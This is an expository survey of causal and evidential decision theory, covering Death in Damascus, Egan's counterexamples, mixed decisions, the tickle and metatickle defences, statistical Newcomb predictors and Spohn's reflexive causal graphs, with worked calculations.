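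In the Damascus case, neither act passes the test, because each is worth less than the other once the man supposes he has decided on it. If he supposes he has decided to go to Aleppo, p is 1, so going is worth 0 and staying in Damascus is worth 90. If he supposes he has decided to stay, p is 0, so going is worth 80 and staying is worth 10.

Other problems have more than one ratifiable act, and deliberation can settle on the worse one. In Skyrms's example of a "nice demon", Act 1 yields a utility of 1 if the demon predicted it, and Act 2 yields 2 if the demon predicted it. Otherwise the agent gets nothing. The agent is certain that the demon has predicted correctly. If the agent starts 90% sure that it will do Act 1, then Act 1 has an expected utility of 0.9 and Act 2 only 0.2, so the agent becomes even more confident that it will do Act 1. The same happens whenever its starting credence in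 doing Act 1 is above two-thirds, although every agent that does Act 2 gets twice as much.

### Egan's counterexamples

Egan (2005) argues in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* that CDT is false, using cases with the structure of Death in Damascus. In the best-known case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button.

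Arntzenius (2008) assigns numbers to the case in *No Regrets*. Pressing is worth −100 if the agent is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, and not pressing is worth 0. The agent's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it would be 0.9 if he learned that he was going to press and 0 if he learned that he wasn't. Under CDT, the expected value of pressing is initially 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so CDT seems to recommend pressing. Once the agent is sure he will press, the expected value falls to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89.

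Egan thinks that pressing is clearly irrational, and reports that nearly everyone he has asked agrees. He argues that CDT evaluates acts using the agent's initial views about what causes what, so it can recommend an act even when the agent is confident that it would turn out worse than the alternative. He makes the same complaint about CDT's advice in cases involving oracles. If a reliable oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you, you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. Poisoning the neighbours' dogs is a waste of effort, but CDT can recommend it if you think it would probably work. Egan admits that he has no better theory.

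### Regret and mixed decisions

Arntzenius is less sure that pressing is irrational. It bothers him that a causal decision theorist with the button can foresee that they will regret either choice as soon as they make it. He thinks a rational person should never be in this position, and calls this principle "Piaf's maxim" after Édith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem does not violate the maxim, since an agent that decides to take both still prefers to do so.

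Arntzenius's solution is to allow "mixed decisions", which give each act a probability. Game theorists often think of these as leaving the choice to a randomising device. Arntzenius objects that people rarely have such a device, and that an agent with one would face a different problem with more options. On his view, an agent makes a mixed decision just by ending its deliberation with particular credences about its acts. He admits that this is odd, because decision theory then evaluates those credences instead of the rationality of the acts.

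On this view, a rational agent's credences must be in equilibrium. In the button case, pressing is worth 10 − 110x, where x is the agent's credence that he is a psychopath. This is zero when x is 1/11, which requires a credence in pressing of about 10.1%. (Arntzenius gives 9/110 for x, but pressing would then still be worth 1.) Arntzenius shows that some equilibrium exists whenever the updating rule is continuous and there are finitely many acts and states. He adds that if there are several, an ideally rational agent will be in one with the highest utility, which would mean Act 2 in the nice demon case. This requirement is very close to FixDT's second constraint.

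Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius miscalculates the value of these decisions. Suppose an animal shelter tosses a coin and sends you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. A friend proposes that you bet $100 on Tim being a dog if Tom is a cat, and on Tim being a cat if Tom is a dog. Each bet would be fair by itself, so the average of their values is zero. But you are certain to lose $100, because the coin toss decides both which bet you make and which bet would win.

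Arntzenius likewise values a mixed decision at the average value of the acts in it. At equilibrium in Damascus, this average is 45. But Death predicts where the man will actually be, however he gets there. The man can expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 if he ends up in Aleppo and 10 if he ends up in Damascus, so the mixed decision is worth only 0.4375 × 0 + 0.5625 × 10, or about 5.6.

The man would regret this decision once he had made it, since simply going to either city still looks to be worth 45. Changing the probabilities does not help, because a decision to go to Aleppo with probability p is worth 10 − 10p, while going there for certain is worth eight times as much, 80 − 80p. Plommer proves that no mixed decision is ratifiable in any case of this type, as long as each act remains equally strong evidence about the state however the agent comes to perform it. In his version of the button case,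 with slightly different numbers, the mixed decision is worth about −4.3 instead of the 0 that Arntzenius's method gives.

Randomising helps against a predictor that can foresee only the probabilities of the agent's acts, not which act will result. But Skyrms had already warned that a predictor might foresee the outcome of the randomisation too, and that randomising might itself reduce the agent's payoff. Arntzenius has therefore not found a general way to avoid regret. His claim about which credences the agent should end up with is separate, and Plommer thinks Joyce has a better argument for it.

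### Acting only on full information

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) denies that CDT recommends acting on initial credences in these cases. He compares Egan's agents to a blackjack player who can look at her face-down card for free but decides whether to take another card without looking. Her calculation may be correct, but she shouldn't act on it before she looks. Under Joyce's principle of Full Information, an agent should act on its expected utilities only if its credences take account of all the freely available evidence about what its acts are likely to cause. Its current preference for one act can be part of this evidence.

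Joyce's main example is another of Egan's cases, the murder lesion. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. Joyce supposes that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 80% of them would shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30 and not shooting is worth 0. Shooting therefore has an initial expected utility of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

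The same figures give the agent only a 24% credence that it will shoot. Joyce argues that this credence is unstable. An agent that thinks shooting is best, and that it is free to do what it thinks best, should become more confident that it will shoot, and therefore that it has the lesion. When its credence that it has the lesion reaches 25%, shooting is worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as not shooting. The agent's preferences then give it no further evidence, and Joyce concludes that it may do either.

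At this point, the agent's confidence that it will shoot depends on how it links its acts to the lesion. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) compares two ways of updating. In "free" updating, the agent holds fixed how strongly each act indicates the lesion. In "constrained" updating, it holds fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot. With the figures above, its final credence in shooting is about 32% under free updating and 27.5% under constrained updating. Joyce prefers constrained updating, in which the agent does not see itself as an exception to the statistics, but says he has no principled argument against free updating. The Damascus calculation used free updating, since it held Death's accuracy at 90% for each city.

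Joyce agrees with Arntzenius that the agent should reason its way to equilibrium, but denies that foreseen regret makes a choice irrational. If an expert tells you that you will regret eating an extremely hot pepper, you have a reason not to eat it, because the warning lowers the expected utility of eating it now. At equilibrium in the murder lesion, the agent knows it will regret whatever it does. But it thinks there is a 25% chance that the facts would justify regretting shooting, and a 75% chance that they would justify regretting not shooting. A miss is three times as bad as a hit is good, so these considerations cancel out, and the expected utilities already include them.

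Requiring an agent to choose ratifiable acts can also lead to terrible choices. Joyce discusses an example of Anil Gupta's in which people inclined to smoke cigars would be slightly better off with cigarettes, and people inclined to smoke cigarettes would be slightly better off with cigars. Both would be much worse off if they didn't smoke. People inclined not to smoke would be slightly worse off if they did. Abstaining is therefore the only ratifiable option, but an agent that is almost certain it is inclined to smoke would be crazy to abstain.

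Armendt thinks that CDT needs neither Joyce's principle nor Arntzenius's. His "Simple Response" is that CDT recommends whichever act has the highest expected utility given the agent's current credences, so its recommendation changes when they do. Egan criticises a recommendation based on the agent's initial credences by using credences the agent has only later, when CDT would no longer make that recommendation. Armendt also suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from deliberating for exactly one step. If the agent deliberates further and comes to expect that it won't shoot, it has reason to think it lacks the lesion, and shooting looks good again.

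The Simple Response also applies to an agent that has to stop deliberating early. If the man in Damascus runs out of time at p = 0.5, Armendt would tell him to stay, because staying is then worth 50 and leaving 40. Joyce's principle doesn't cover this case because it applies only when further deliberation has no downside, which Armendt points out is seldom true. He expects Joyce to agree that acting before equilibrium can be rational when the downside is large enough. They disagree about an agent that could keep deliberating with no downside but stops at its initial credences. Joyce's principle forbids the agent to act on those credences, while the Simple Response permits it to press the button. This makes Armendt's reply to Egan less satisfying than Joyce's.

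### What to do at equilibrium

An agent at equilibrium still has to act. Joyce and Armendt say it should "pick", as a shopper picks one of several identical tins. Armendt adds that people who recognise this kind of problem need not work out the equilibrium, which would be very hard in complicated cases. They can rule out options that would not survive deliberation and pick one of the rest.

Picking a city doesn't make the man's beliefs stable, since whichever one he picks will start to look like the worse one. Joyce replies that if the man can revoke his choice, it leads him back to equilibrium. If he can't, his regret comes too late to be a reason for choosing differently.

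A more serious difficulty is that the man values each city at 45, although he knows Death finds nine out of ten people in his position. Men who stay in Damascus average 10, and men who ride to Aleppo average 0. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper critical of CDT, presents Arif Ahmed's 2014 counterexample to Joyce's approach, in which the man can pay a small fee to let a coin choose the city, and Death cannot predict how the coin will land.

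Suppose the fee is 1. The man then survives half the time and makes the journey half the time, so the coin is worth 50 − 5 − 1 = 44. This is far more than people get by choosing a city themselves, but an agent that follows CDT will never pay for the coin. Whatever he believes about Death's location, the expected utilities of the two cities add up to 90, so at least one of them is worth 45 or more. The coin therefore never looks best to him, whether he stops deliberating early or continues to equilibrium.

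A causal decision theorist can reply that Death is already in one of the two cities, and that the man should not pay to avoid a correlation he cannot affect. This is the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed (2010) had argued in *Smokers and psychos* that anyone who is not persuaded to reject CDT by Newcomb's problem should not be persuaded by Egan's cases either. The coin seems harder to dismiss. Two-boxers often explain their poor results by saying that the predictor rewards irrational people, but Death does not reward any way of choosing. He goes where he expects to find the man, so the man has good reason to want to be unpredictable.

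### Newcomb's problem again

Deliberation does not change CDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem. Let p now be the agent's credence that it will take one box. Taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking one, so the status quo is worth $1,000p less than taking both. If utility equals dollars and k = 1,000, the Nash map gives p′ = p / (1 + p). If p starts at ½, it falls to ⅓, then ¼, then ⅕, and the agent gradually becomes certain that it will take both boxes.

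With a 99% accurate predictor, the agent's expected winnings from taking both boxes fall from $501,000 to about $11,000 as it becomes surer that it will take both, but its expected winnings from taking one box fall by the same amount. Being more cautious about money would not change which option it prefers, provided it always prefers more money to less.

Joyce thinks philosophers overlooked the importance of act credences in CDT because, when one act dominates, the agent gets the same answer from its initial credences as from its final ones. He illustrates this with a version of the murder lesion problem in which missing is worth 1 instead of −30. Shooting is then worth 10 − 9x, where x is the agent's credence that it has the lesion. This is never below 1, so the agent should shoot no matter what it learns about itself.

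Skyrms draws a stronger conclusion about agents that know themselves well. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act. If an agent knows in advance that it will maximise U and how it would break any tie, it must be certain from the start that it will take both boxes. In a problem like Damascus, which has no ratifiable act, an agent cannot consistently know this much about itself. It can know that it will maximise U only if it does not know how it would break a tie and its credences are already at equilibrium.

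## Does knowing one's own mind cancel the evidence that a choice provides?

An agent that follows CDT deliberates partly to learn what the predictor has probably done. For an agent that follows EDT, deliberation might also remove the reason for taking only one box. If the agent learns whatever the predictor noticed about it, its choice may give it no new evidence about the prediction. Some defenders of EDT have welcomed this idea because it would let them take both boxes without adding causation to their theory.

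### Screening off

A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. The pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm. In the same way, a fact T screens off an act A from a state S if P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

The smoking lesion problem shows how this could help EDT. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and exactly those people get cancer. Of the people with the lesion, 80% crave cigarettes, compared with 20% of everyone else. With or without the lesion, 90% of people who feel the craving smoke, as do 10% of people who don't feel it. Then 74% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 26% of non-smokers. But among people who feel the craving, 80% have the lesion whether they smoke or not.

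An agent that notices its craving therefore already has the bad news. With the utilities used earlier, smoking is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining is worth 0.8 × (−10) = −8, so EDT now recommends smoking. It also recommends smoking if the agent notices that it has no craving, because smoking is then worth −1 and abstaining −2. Philosophers call this argument the "tickle defence", where the tickle is the craving. Neal finds it a little too clever. He suspects that causal reasoning leads nearly everyone to think the agent should smoke, and that they come up with the tickle afterwards to justify that conclusion.

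### The metatickle defence

Newcomb's problem mentions no craving. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, which is its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. This is the "metatickle". His argument has four steps:

1. Something about the agent, the common cause C, explains both the forecast and the choice.
2. C can influence a rational agent's choice only by influencing its beliefs and desires, because these are what it bases its choice on.
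3. Given a full description T of those beliefs and desires, C therefore makes no further difference to the choice: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
4. Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so once the agent knows T, its act is no evidence about C, and hence no evidence about the forecast.

For an agent that knows T, P(full | one box) and P(full | two boxes) are equal. EDT then uses the same probabilities as CDT, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Richard Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. He held that an agent acts on the credences and desires it has at the end of deliberation, and that by then it can anticipate its choice so well that the act itself adds no evidence.

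The argument has a gap, because people may not do what they choose. Suppose that people with the lesion who decide not to smoke often smoke anyway, while people without it never do. Smoking after deciding not to would then be evidence of the lesion, even for someone who knew exactly what they had decided. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* closes this gap by also assuming that any tendency of the agent to fail to do what they chose is symmetric.

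Step 2 is more doubtful. A common cause might affect which decision rule a person uses. Eells thought this impossible for rational people, but Neal points out that Eells's reply requires everyone involved to have worked out the correct decision theory. Decades of argument about Newcomb's problem suggest that careful people can remain wrong about which theory is correct.

Neal describes a version of the smoking lesion in which everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts. Smoking still correlates with cancer, although a randomized trial found that it had no effect on cancer rates. The remaining explanation is that the lesion makes people more likely to use a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Because everyone wants to smoke, agents can't tell from their own desire whether they have the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks the agent should smoke here too, and he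 doubts that anyone could expect to avoid cancer by doing what they consider irrational.

Newcomb's problem is closer to this version than to the original, since its participants all know the same rules and all want money. Eells could add the agent's decision rule to T. That would help an agent that already knows which rule it follows, but not one that is still deciding between EDT and CDT.

### Skyrms's objection

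Even if full self-knowledge would make EDT and CDT agree, the agent must first acquire it. Skyrms examined what would happen if an agent tried to do so by deliberating, and found that the process can stop before the agent fully knows its own mind.

Let p be the agent's credence that it will take both boxes. Eells and Jeffrey both thought of the end of deliberation as a point at which the agent is nearly certain what it will do. Skyrms therefore assumed that the gap between P(full | one box) and P(full | two boxes) depends on p, and that it shrinks continuously to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. One formula with this shape is

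gap = 3.2p(1 − p).

At p = ½ the gap is 0.8, which is what a 90% accurate predictor would produce. For an agent that follows EDT,

V(one box) − V(two boxes) = 1,000,000 × gap − 1,000,

so the agent is indifferent when the gap is 0.001. Solving 3.2p(1 − p) = 0.001 gives p ≈ 0.0003 and p ≈ 0.9997.

| Credence in taking both boxes (p) | Gap | Advantage of one-boxing under EDT | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|
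| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | −$680 | Rises |
| 0.0003 | 0.001 | $0 | None |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | $30,680 | Falls |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | $799,000 | Falls |
| 0.99 | 0.032 | $30,680 | Falls |
| 0.9997 | 0.001 | $0 | None |
| 0.9999 | 0.0003 | −$680 | Rises |

If p starts between the two values at which the acts tie, it falls to about 0.0003. This equilibrium is stable because if p falls any lower, taking both boxes looks better and p rises again. The equilibrium at 0.9997 is unstable, and only an agent that starts above it ends up certain that it will take both boxes. Every other agent ends up 99.97% sure that it will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". EDT arguably permits either act at this point, whereas CDT never permits taking one box.

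The agent can get stuck with any formula that keeps the gap above 0.001 for middle values of p and makes it fall continuously to zero at both ends of p's range.

Eells replied with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to act and so avoids states of indecision as time runs out. Huttegger objects that whether someone tends to rush or procrastinate is not part of their preferences about the outcomes. A theory that relies on this tendency is no longer EDT, so it can't show that EDT agrees with CDT. He also doubts that urgency by itself would lead to two-boxing.

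### Letting the correlation fade

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's assumption that deliberation moves toward whichever act currently looks better, but drops the assumption that the gap depends on p. He thinks Skyrms wrongly equated being fully informed about one's own attitudes with being certain what one will do, since someone can understand their own mind completely and still be undecided.

In his model, the two conditional probabilities move toward each other as deliberation goes on, however p changes, and they stay equal once they meet. Suppose they start at 0.9 and 0.1 and each round of reflection halves the gap. After nine rounds the gap is about 0.0016, and taking one box still looks about $560 better. After ten rounds it is about 0.0008, and taking both looks about $220 better. This advantage approaches $1,000 as the gap closes. The agent may lean toward one box for a long time, but it eventually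 becomes certain that it will take both.

When the two acts tie, p stops changing, and in Skyrms's model everything else stops changing too. Huttegger's agent keeps reflecting, because the remaining correlation between its act and the forecast means it may have more to learn about itself. If that correlation weakens any further, the tie breaks in favor of two-boxing.

In this example both probabilities end at ½, which is a strange belief about a good predictor. Huttegger traces this to the simplifying assumption that the two probabilities add to 1. Without it, the agent can end up certain that it will take both boxes and that the opaque box is empty.

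In the model, the agent two-boxes because deliberation closes the gap, so the result depends on whether deliberation would in fact close it. Huttegger thinks it would for an agent that acts with "integrity", meaning that its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule it considers correct. But an agent might believe that the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent can discover by reflecting. It would then expect hidden factors to influence its choice, and some of the correlation would remain. Huttegger describes such an agent as expecting not to be fully effective, and accepts that one-boxing may still be rational for it under EDT.

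With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing unless self-knowledge removes almost all of the predictor's advantage. If a predictor would still be right 51% of the time about agents with exactly this agent's self-knowledge, the gap is 0.02 and the expected payoff from one-boxing is $19,000 higher.

David Lewis had already objected that the tickle defence shows only that fully rational agents never face a Newcomb problem, when partly rational agents need advice too. Huttegger answers that he is comparing EDT and CDT at their best, and that CDT also makes heavy demands, such as having credences about every relevant causal relationship. That is a fair way to compare two ideals, but the predictor in the usual story is impressive because it seems to know people better than they know themselves, and the reconciliation of EDT and CDT is most likely to fail for agents facing such a predictor.

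### When neither act dominates

Once the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks the box is equally likely to be full whichever act it chooses, taking both boxes is better, however high or low that probability is. Many other problems have no dominant act, so the best choice depends on the agent's final probabilities. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* argues that in such cases Eells's process would not always settle on the right act, even if it removed every correlation without a causal basis. *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) likewise holds that ideal followers of EDT and CDT would still act differently in some of these cases.

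*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* applies Huttegger's model to one of these problems. As in the previous section, survival is worth 100, the ride to Aleppo subtracts 10, and Death predicts correctly 90% of the time. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the man stays in Damascus, and y the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the man goes there. Under EDT, staying is worth 100x and going is worth 100(1 − y) − 10, so staying is better whenever x + y is more than 0.9.

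At the start, x is 0.1 and y is 0.9, so their sum is 1 and the man leans toward staying. If the two probabilities approach each other at the same speed, they meet at 0.5 and their sum never changes, so the man becomes certain that he will stay. Under CDT, deliberation with the same figures left him 56.25% confident of staying and indifferent between the cities.

If only y moved, both probabilities would end at 0.1 and the man would go to Aleppo instead. The paper considers this less reasonable, since both starting figures reflect Death's reliability and there is no reason to treat them differently, but Huttegger's conditions allow it. To reproduce the causal agent's final state, the probabilities would have to change in a particular way and become equal at exactly the right moment. The metatickle defence therefore does not make EDT and CDT equivalent in general, even for agents with perfect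 self-knowledge.

### A predictor that relies on statistics

Whether self-knowledge screens off the forecast also depends on how the predictor works. Neal works out how accurate a predictor could be if it only sorted people into categories, without simulating their thoughts.

In his first example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each group, it correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both, it must make some forecasts at random, so it forecasts one box for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large group. It then correctly predicts 77% of each type.

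An example with three groups gives at most 70.7%. Another gives 94.1%, with all the one-boxers in a tenth of the population. Only 40% of people in that tenth take one box, yet the predictor has to forecast one box for nearly all of them.

Gathering the statistics would take some deception. People may not act as they say they would in a hypothetical case, so the predictor would have to use faked evidence to persuade a sample of them that it was already accurate. If it could not predict their choices as accurately as it had claimed, it would claim a lower accuracy to new people, and repeat this until its claimed and actual accuracy matched. Neal thinks this would be costly and unethical but possible.

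He also discusses an experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992), who falsely told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers. Sixty-five percent took one box. A simple rule based on those answers would have been right about 70% of the time, but Shafir and Tversky chose the rule after seeing the choices, so that figure is probably too high.

### What the agent may know about itself

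EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's record is still informative given everything the agent knows. Neal describes a contestant whom the predictor asked only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, just as the choice to smoke gave no further evidence once the agent knew about the craving.

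But an agent can know a lot without cancelling the evidence that its choice provides. It can know all the categories, how people in each one choose and how the predictor treats them, as long as it doesn't know which category it belongs to. Such ignorance is plausible if the categories depend on brain volume or genes. The agent can also know its own category if it has no idea how people in that category choose and nothing else sets the category apart.

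Neal calculates how confident the agent should be that the forecast matches its choice when the predictor is 70% accurate overall and the agent starts with no view about how common one-boxing is in either of two categories of people. If the categories are equally large, the agent should be exactly 70% confident. If it knows that one category contains 80% of people and the other 20%, its confidence should be about 72% if it belongs to the larger category and 63% if it belongs to the smaller one.

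Private knowledge has a similar effect. Suppose the agent develops a headache while deliberating, which the predictor could not have known. If half of all participants get headaches, the agent's confidence can stay at 70%. If only a fifth do, it should fall to about 56%, because the predictor's record mostly concerns people without headaches. That is still well above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favor taking one box. Private knowledge would cancel the evidence only if the agent thought itself much more unusual than this.

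### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal then introduces an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills every participant's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Participants know only that the proportion of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, and consider these equally likely.

A participant who sees herself as typical should treat her own choice as a sample from the population. If she takes one box, her credence that one-boxers are the majority becomes

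0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R.

With R = 0.8, EDT values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. Yet in any population, either everyone's opaque box is full or everyone's is empty, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The objection that two-boxers end up poorer therefore fails here, even though one-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor.

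In the standard problem, one-boxers really do leave with more on average, so the impersonal case omits the very fact that they find persuasive. But the predictor that uses categories brings the two cases closer together. These are the average winnings in Neal's first example:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Large group (13.9% of boxes full) | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small group (all boxes full) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
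| Everyone | About $770,000 | About $231,000 |

Two-boxers do better in each group. One-boxers do better overall only because 73% of them belong to the small group, compared with 11% of two-boxers.

An agent that doesn't know its group can accept all these figures and still follow EDT. Taking one box raises its credence that it belongs to the fortunate group from 20% to 73%. But the choice doesn't change which group the agent is in, and if the groups depend on something like place of birth, it is hard to see why the agent should give up $1,000 for evidence that it is in the fortunate one.

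The agent would rarely know why the forecasts succeed. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor might be using church membership, library loans or bowling scores. He argues that the agent should take both boxes if it knew the full explanation, whatever it was, and so should also take both if it doesn't know.

Arif Ahmed rejects this last step. The agent's act is a symptom of what is in the box only until the agent learns the explanation. Ahmed regards the situations before and after as different decision problems, so the right act may differ between them. Neal's scenarios don't refute this position, but they make it less attractive by replacing a mysterious predictor with ordinary facts that nobody would try to change by choosing differently.

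### When agents misjudge their own credences

The metatickle defence works only if the agent knows its own beliefs and desires. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that nobody knows these perfectly. They take the term "luminosity" from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who calls a condition "luminous" if an agent can know that it holds whenever it does. They argue that an agent's "decision situation", made up of its credences, utilities and available acts, is not luminous.

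In one example, Jane has a credence of ½ that it will rain, but is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is not ½ and loses her $1 if it is. By her own estimate, the bet is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50, so the standard theories tell her to accept. But she is bound to lose, because anyone in her decision situation has a credence of ½.

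Isaacs and Levinstein propose "self-confident" versions of EDT and CDT that avoid such bets. These theories replace the agent's credence function c with c*, where c*(X) = c(X | D) and D is a full description of the agent's actual decision situation. Jane does not have to know that D is true. The theories evaluate the bet as if she knew it, and imply that she should decline.

Self-confident EDT therefore provides the benefit of a metatickle even if the agent doesn't notice it. Isaacs and Levinstein apply it to Susan, who is choosing whether to smoke a Camel. She would rather smoke than not, but isn't sure whether she prefers Camels to Marlboros. She thinks that one of these preferences shares a cause with cancer, but she isn't sure which one she associates with it. Accepting the Camel would be evidence about her preference, and so about her health. Self-confident EDT conditions on the preference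 she actually has, so accepting the cigarette provides no further evidence. Susan can work out that this holds whichever brand she prefers, and that she should smoke.

The same method would lead to two-boxing if the predictor had detected only the agent's credences and utilities. It would not help if the predictor had detected which decision rule the agent tends to use, as in Neal's version of the smoking lesion, because D does not include the rule.

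An obvious objection to self-confident decision rules is that nobody can follow advice based on facts they don't know. A self-confident agent would bet her life for a nickel that she is in exactly the decision situation she is in, even while expecting to die. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that the standard theories have the same fault, since they require an agent to act on its credences even when it can't tell what they are. They add that someone building a robot with poor self-knowledge would do well to give it a self-confident decision rule.

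They also appeal to a theorem of I. J. Good, which implies that an agent should expect to decide at least as well using credences conditional on the true answer to a question as using its present credences. The theorem assumes that states are independent of acts, and Newcomb's problem violates this assumption. With a 90% accurate predictor, EDT values taking only the opaque box at $900,000. If the agent looked inside that box first, it would take both boxes whatever it saw. It would therefore expect only $501,000 from looking if it thought the box equally likely to be full or empty, so it would pay to avoid looking.

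Isaacs and Levinstein consider this a defect in EDT. They argue that conditioning on true information makes credences more accurate in expectation, so it cannot make them worse for making decisions. A convinced one-boxer will disagree, because the extra information removes the correlation that made one-boxing worthwhile.

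## Should the agent's own decision or policy appear in the model as a cause of the prediction?

The metatickle defence is meant to cancel the correlation between a choice and a prediction of it. Another approach keeps the correlation and explains it causally. Taking one box today can't affect a forecast made yesterday, but an earlier step in the process that leads to the act, such as the agent's decision or the rule it decides by, may have helped produce the forecast. If the agent can treat itself as controlling that step, it has a causal reason to take one box.

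Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, develops this idea for decisions. He complains that most of the literature uses a single node for both deciding and acting. His graphs separate the action node, which stands for what the agent does, from the decision node, which stands for the state of mind that causes the action. That state consists of the agent's beliefs, its desires and the intention they lead to. Spohn calls a graph with decision nodes "reflexive" because the agent's model then includes its own decision situation.

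### The toxin puzzle

Spohn begins with a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you have formed the intention to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A "cerebroscope" will check whether you have the intention, and the reward depends only on its reading. You would gladly be ill for $10,000. But by noon the reading will already have been taken, so you will have no reason to drink. Since you can foresee this, it seems you cannot form the intention.

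The ordinary graph of this problem has an arrow from drinking to how you feel and another from the machine's reading to the $10,000 reward, but nothing connects drinking with the reading. Suppose that being ill is as bad as losing $500, and let q be your credence that the machine finds the intention. Drinking is worth 10,000q − 500 and not drinking is worth 10,000q, so not drinking is better whatever q is.

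Adding a decision node raises the question of when you decide. If you decide at noon, with the glass in front of you, your decision comes too late to affect the reading, and you should not drink. But the scientist asked for a decision before midnight, and a decision at that time causes both the reading and the drinking. If the machine is 95% accurate, deciding to drink is worth 0.95 × 10,000 − 500 = 9,000, while deciding not to drink is worth 0.05 × 10,000 = 500. So you should decide to drink, and at noon you should drink without reconsidering.

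Spohn holds that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so you can't do better still by planning to decide to drink and then change your mind. Someone who expects to decide again tomorrow has not yet decided. An onlooker, however, may see someone make two opposite decisions about the same act, as when a woman sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later just as firmly no longer wants to.

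Spohn also wants to show that this reasoning fits ordinary causal decision theory, whose graphs have no decision nodes. He gives a procedure for removing the decision from the reflexive graph:

1. Delete the decision node, and draw an arrow between the act and the reading to record that they had a common cause.
2. Point this arrow from the act to the reading, even though the reading comes first.
3. Delete any arrows that lead into the act, because the agent sets the act itself.

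The resulting graph has an arrow running backwards in time, from drinking at noon to a reading the midnight before. The arrow only reflects a common cause that has dropped out of the graph, as Spohn does not believe in backward causation. But an agent that applies the usual rule to this graph will drink.

Spohn's result depends mainly on step 2. When he removes other kinds of node, he points such arrows from the earlier variable to the later one. Here that would give an arrow from the reading to the act, which step 3 would delete, leaving the agent with the ordinary graph and the advice not to drink. Spohn defends the exception by arguing that the timing of the reading makes no difference to the causal structure. If the machine examined you after you drank, the arrow would point forward in time and survive step 3, so it should also survive when the machine examines you earlier. But one could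 also treat the two cases alike by leaving out the arrow in both, since drinking does not cause the reading in either. Spohn's choice makes sense only if the agent should evaluate its decision together with its act, so his argument depends on the reflexive graph.

### Newcomb's problem and the smokers

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. His graph has separate nodes for deciding and acting, and the decision causes the forecast. Eells had already drawn a graph with those two nodes, but he assumed that some further factor, X, causes both the decision and the forecast.

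| | Eells | Spohn |
|---|---|---|
| Causal arrows | X → decision → act; X → forecast | Decision → act; decision → forecast |
| Link left after removing the decision | None between act and forecast | Arrow from act to forecast |
| Recommendation | Take both boxes | Take one box |

The agent's expected winnings from each decision are then the same as under EDT, but Spohn considers himself a causal decision theorist because every arrow in the reflexive graph represents ordinary causation. He would ignore a correlation that came from X.

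Eells's argument about self-knowledge could also be raised about Spohn's graph, because Spohn agrees that a deciding agent knows its own state of mind. Once the agent knows what it has decided, its act gives it no further evidence about the forecast. Spohn therefore removes this knowledge from the model before calculating expected utilities, because an agent's belief about what it is deciding does not help determine which decision is best. He thus keeps a milder form of his 1977 ban on probabilities for acts, allowing them in the reflexive model but not in the smaller model that determines the choice.

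The right graph depends on what the predictor detected. If it relied on church membership or bowling scores, as Neal imagined, then X is the group the agent belongs to and Eells's graph fits. Spohn's graph fits if the predictor detected a settled intention.

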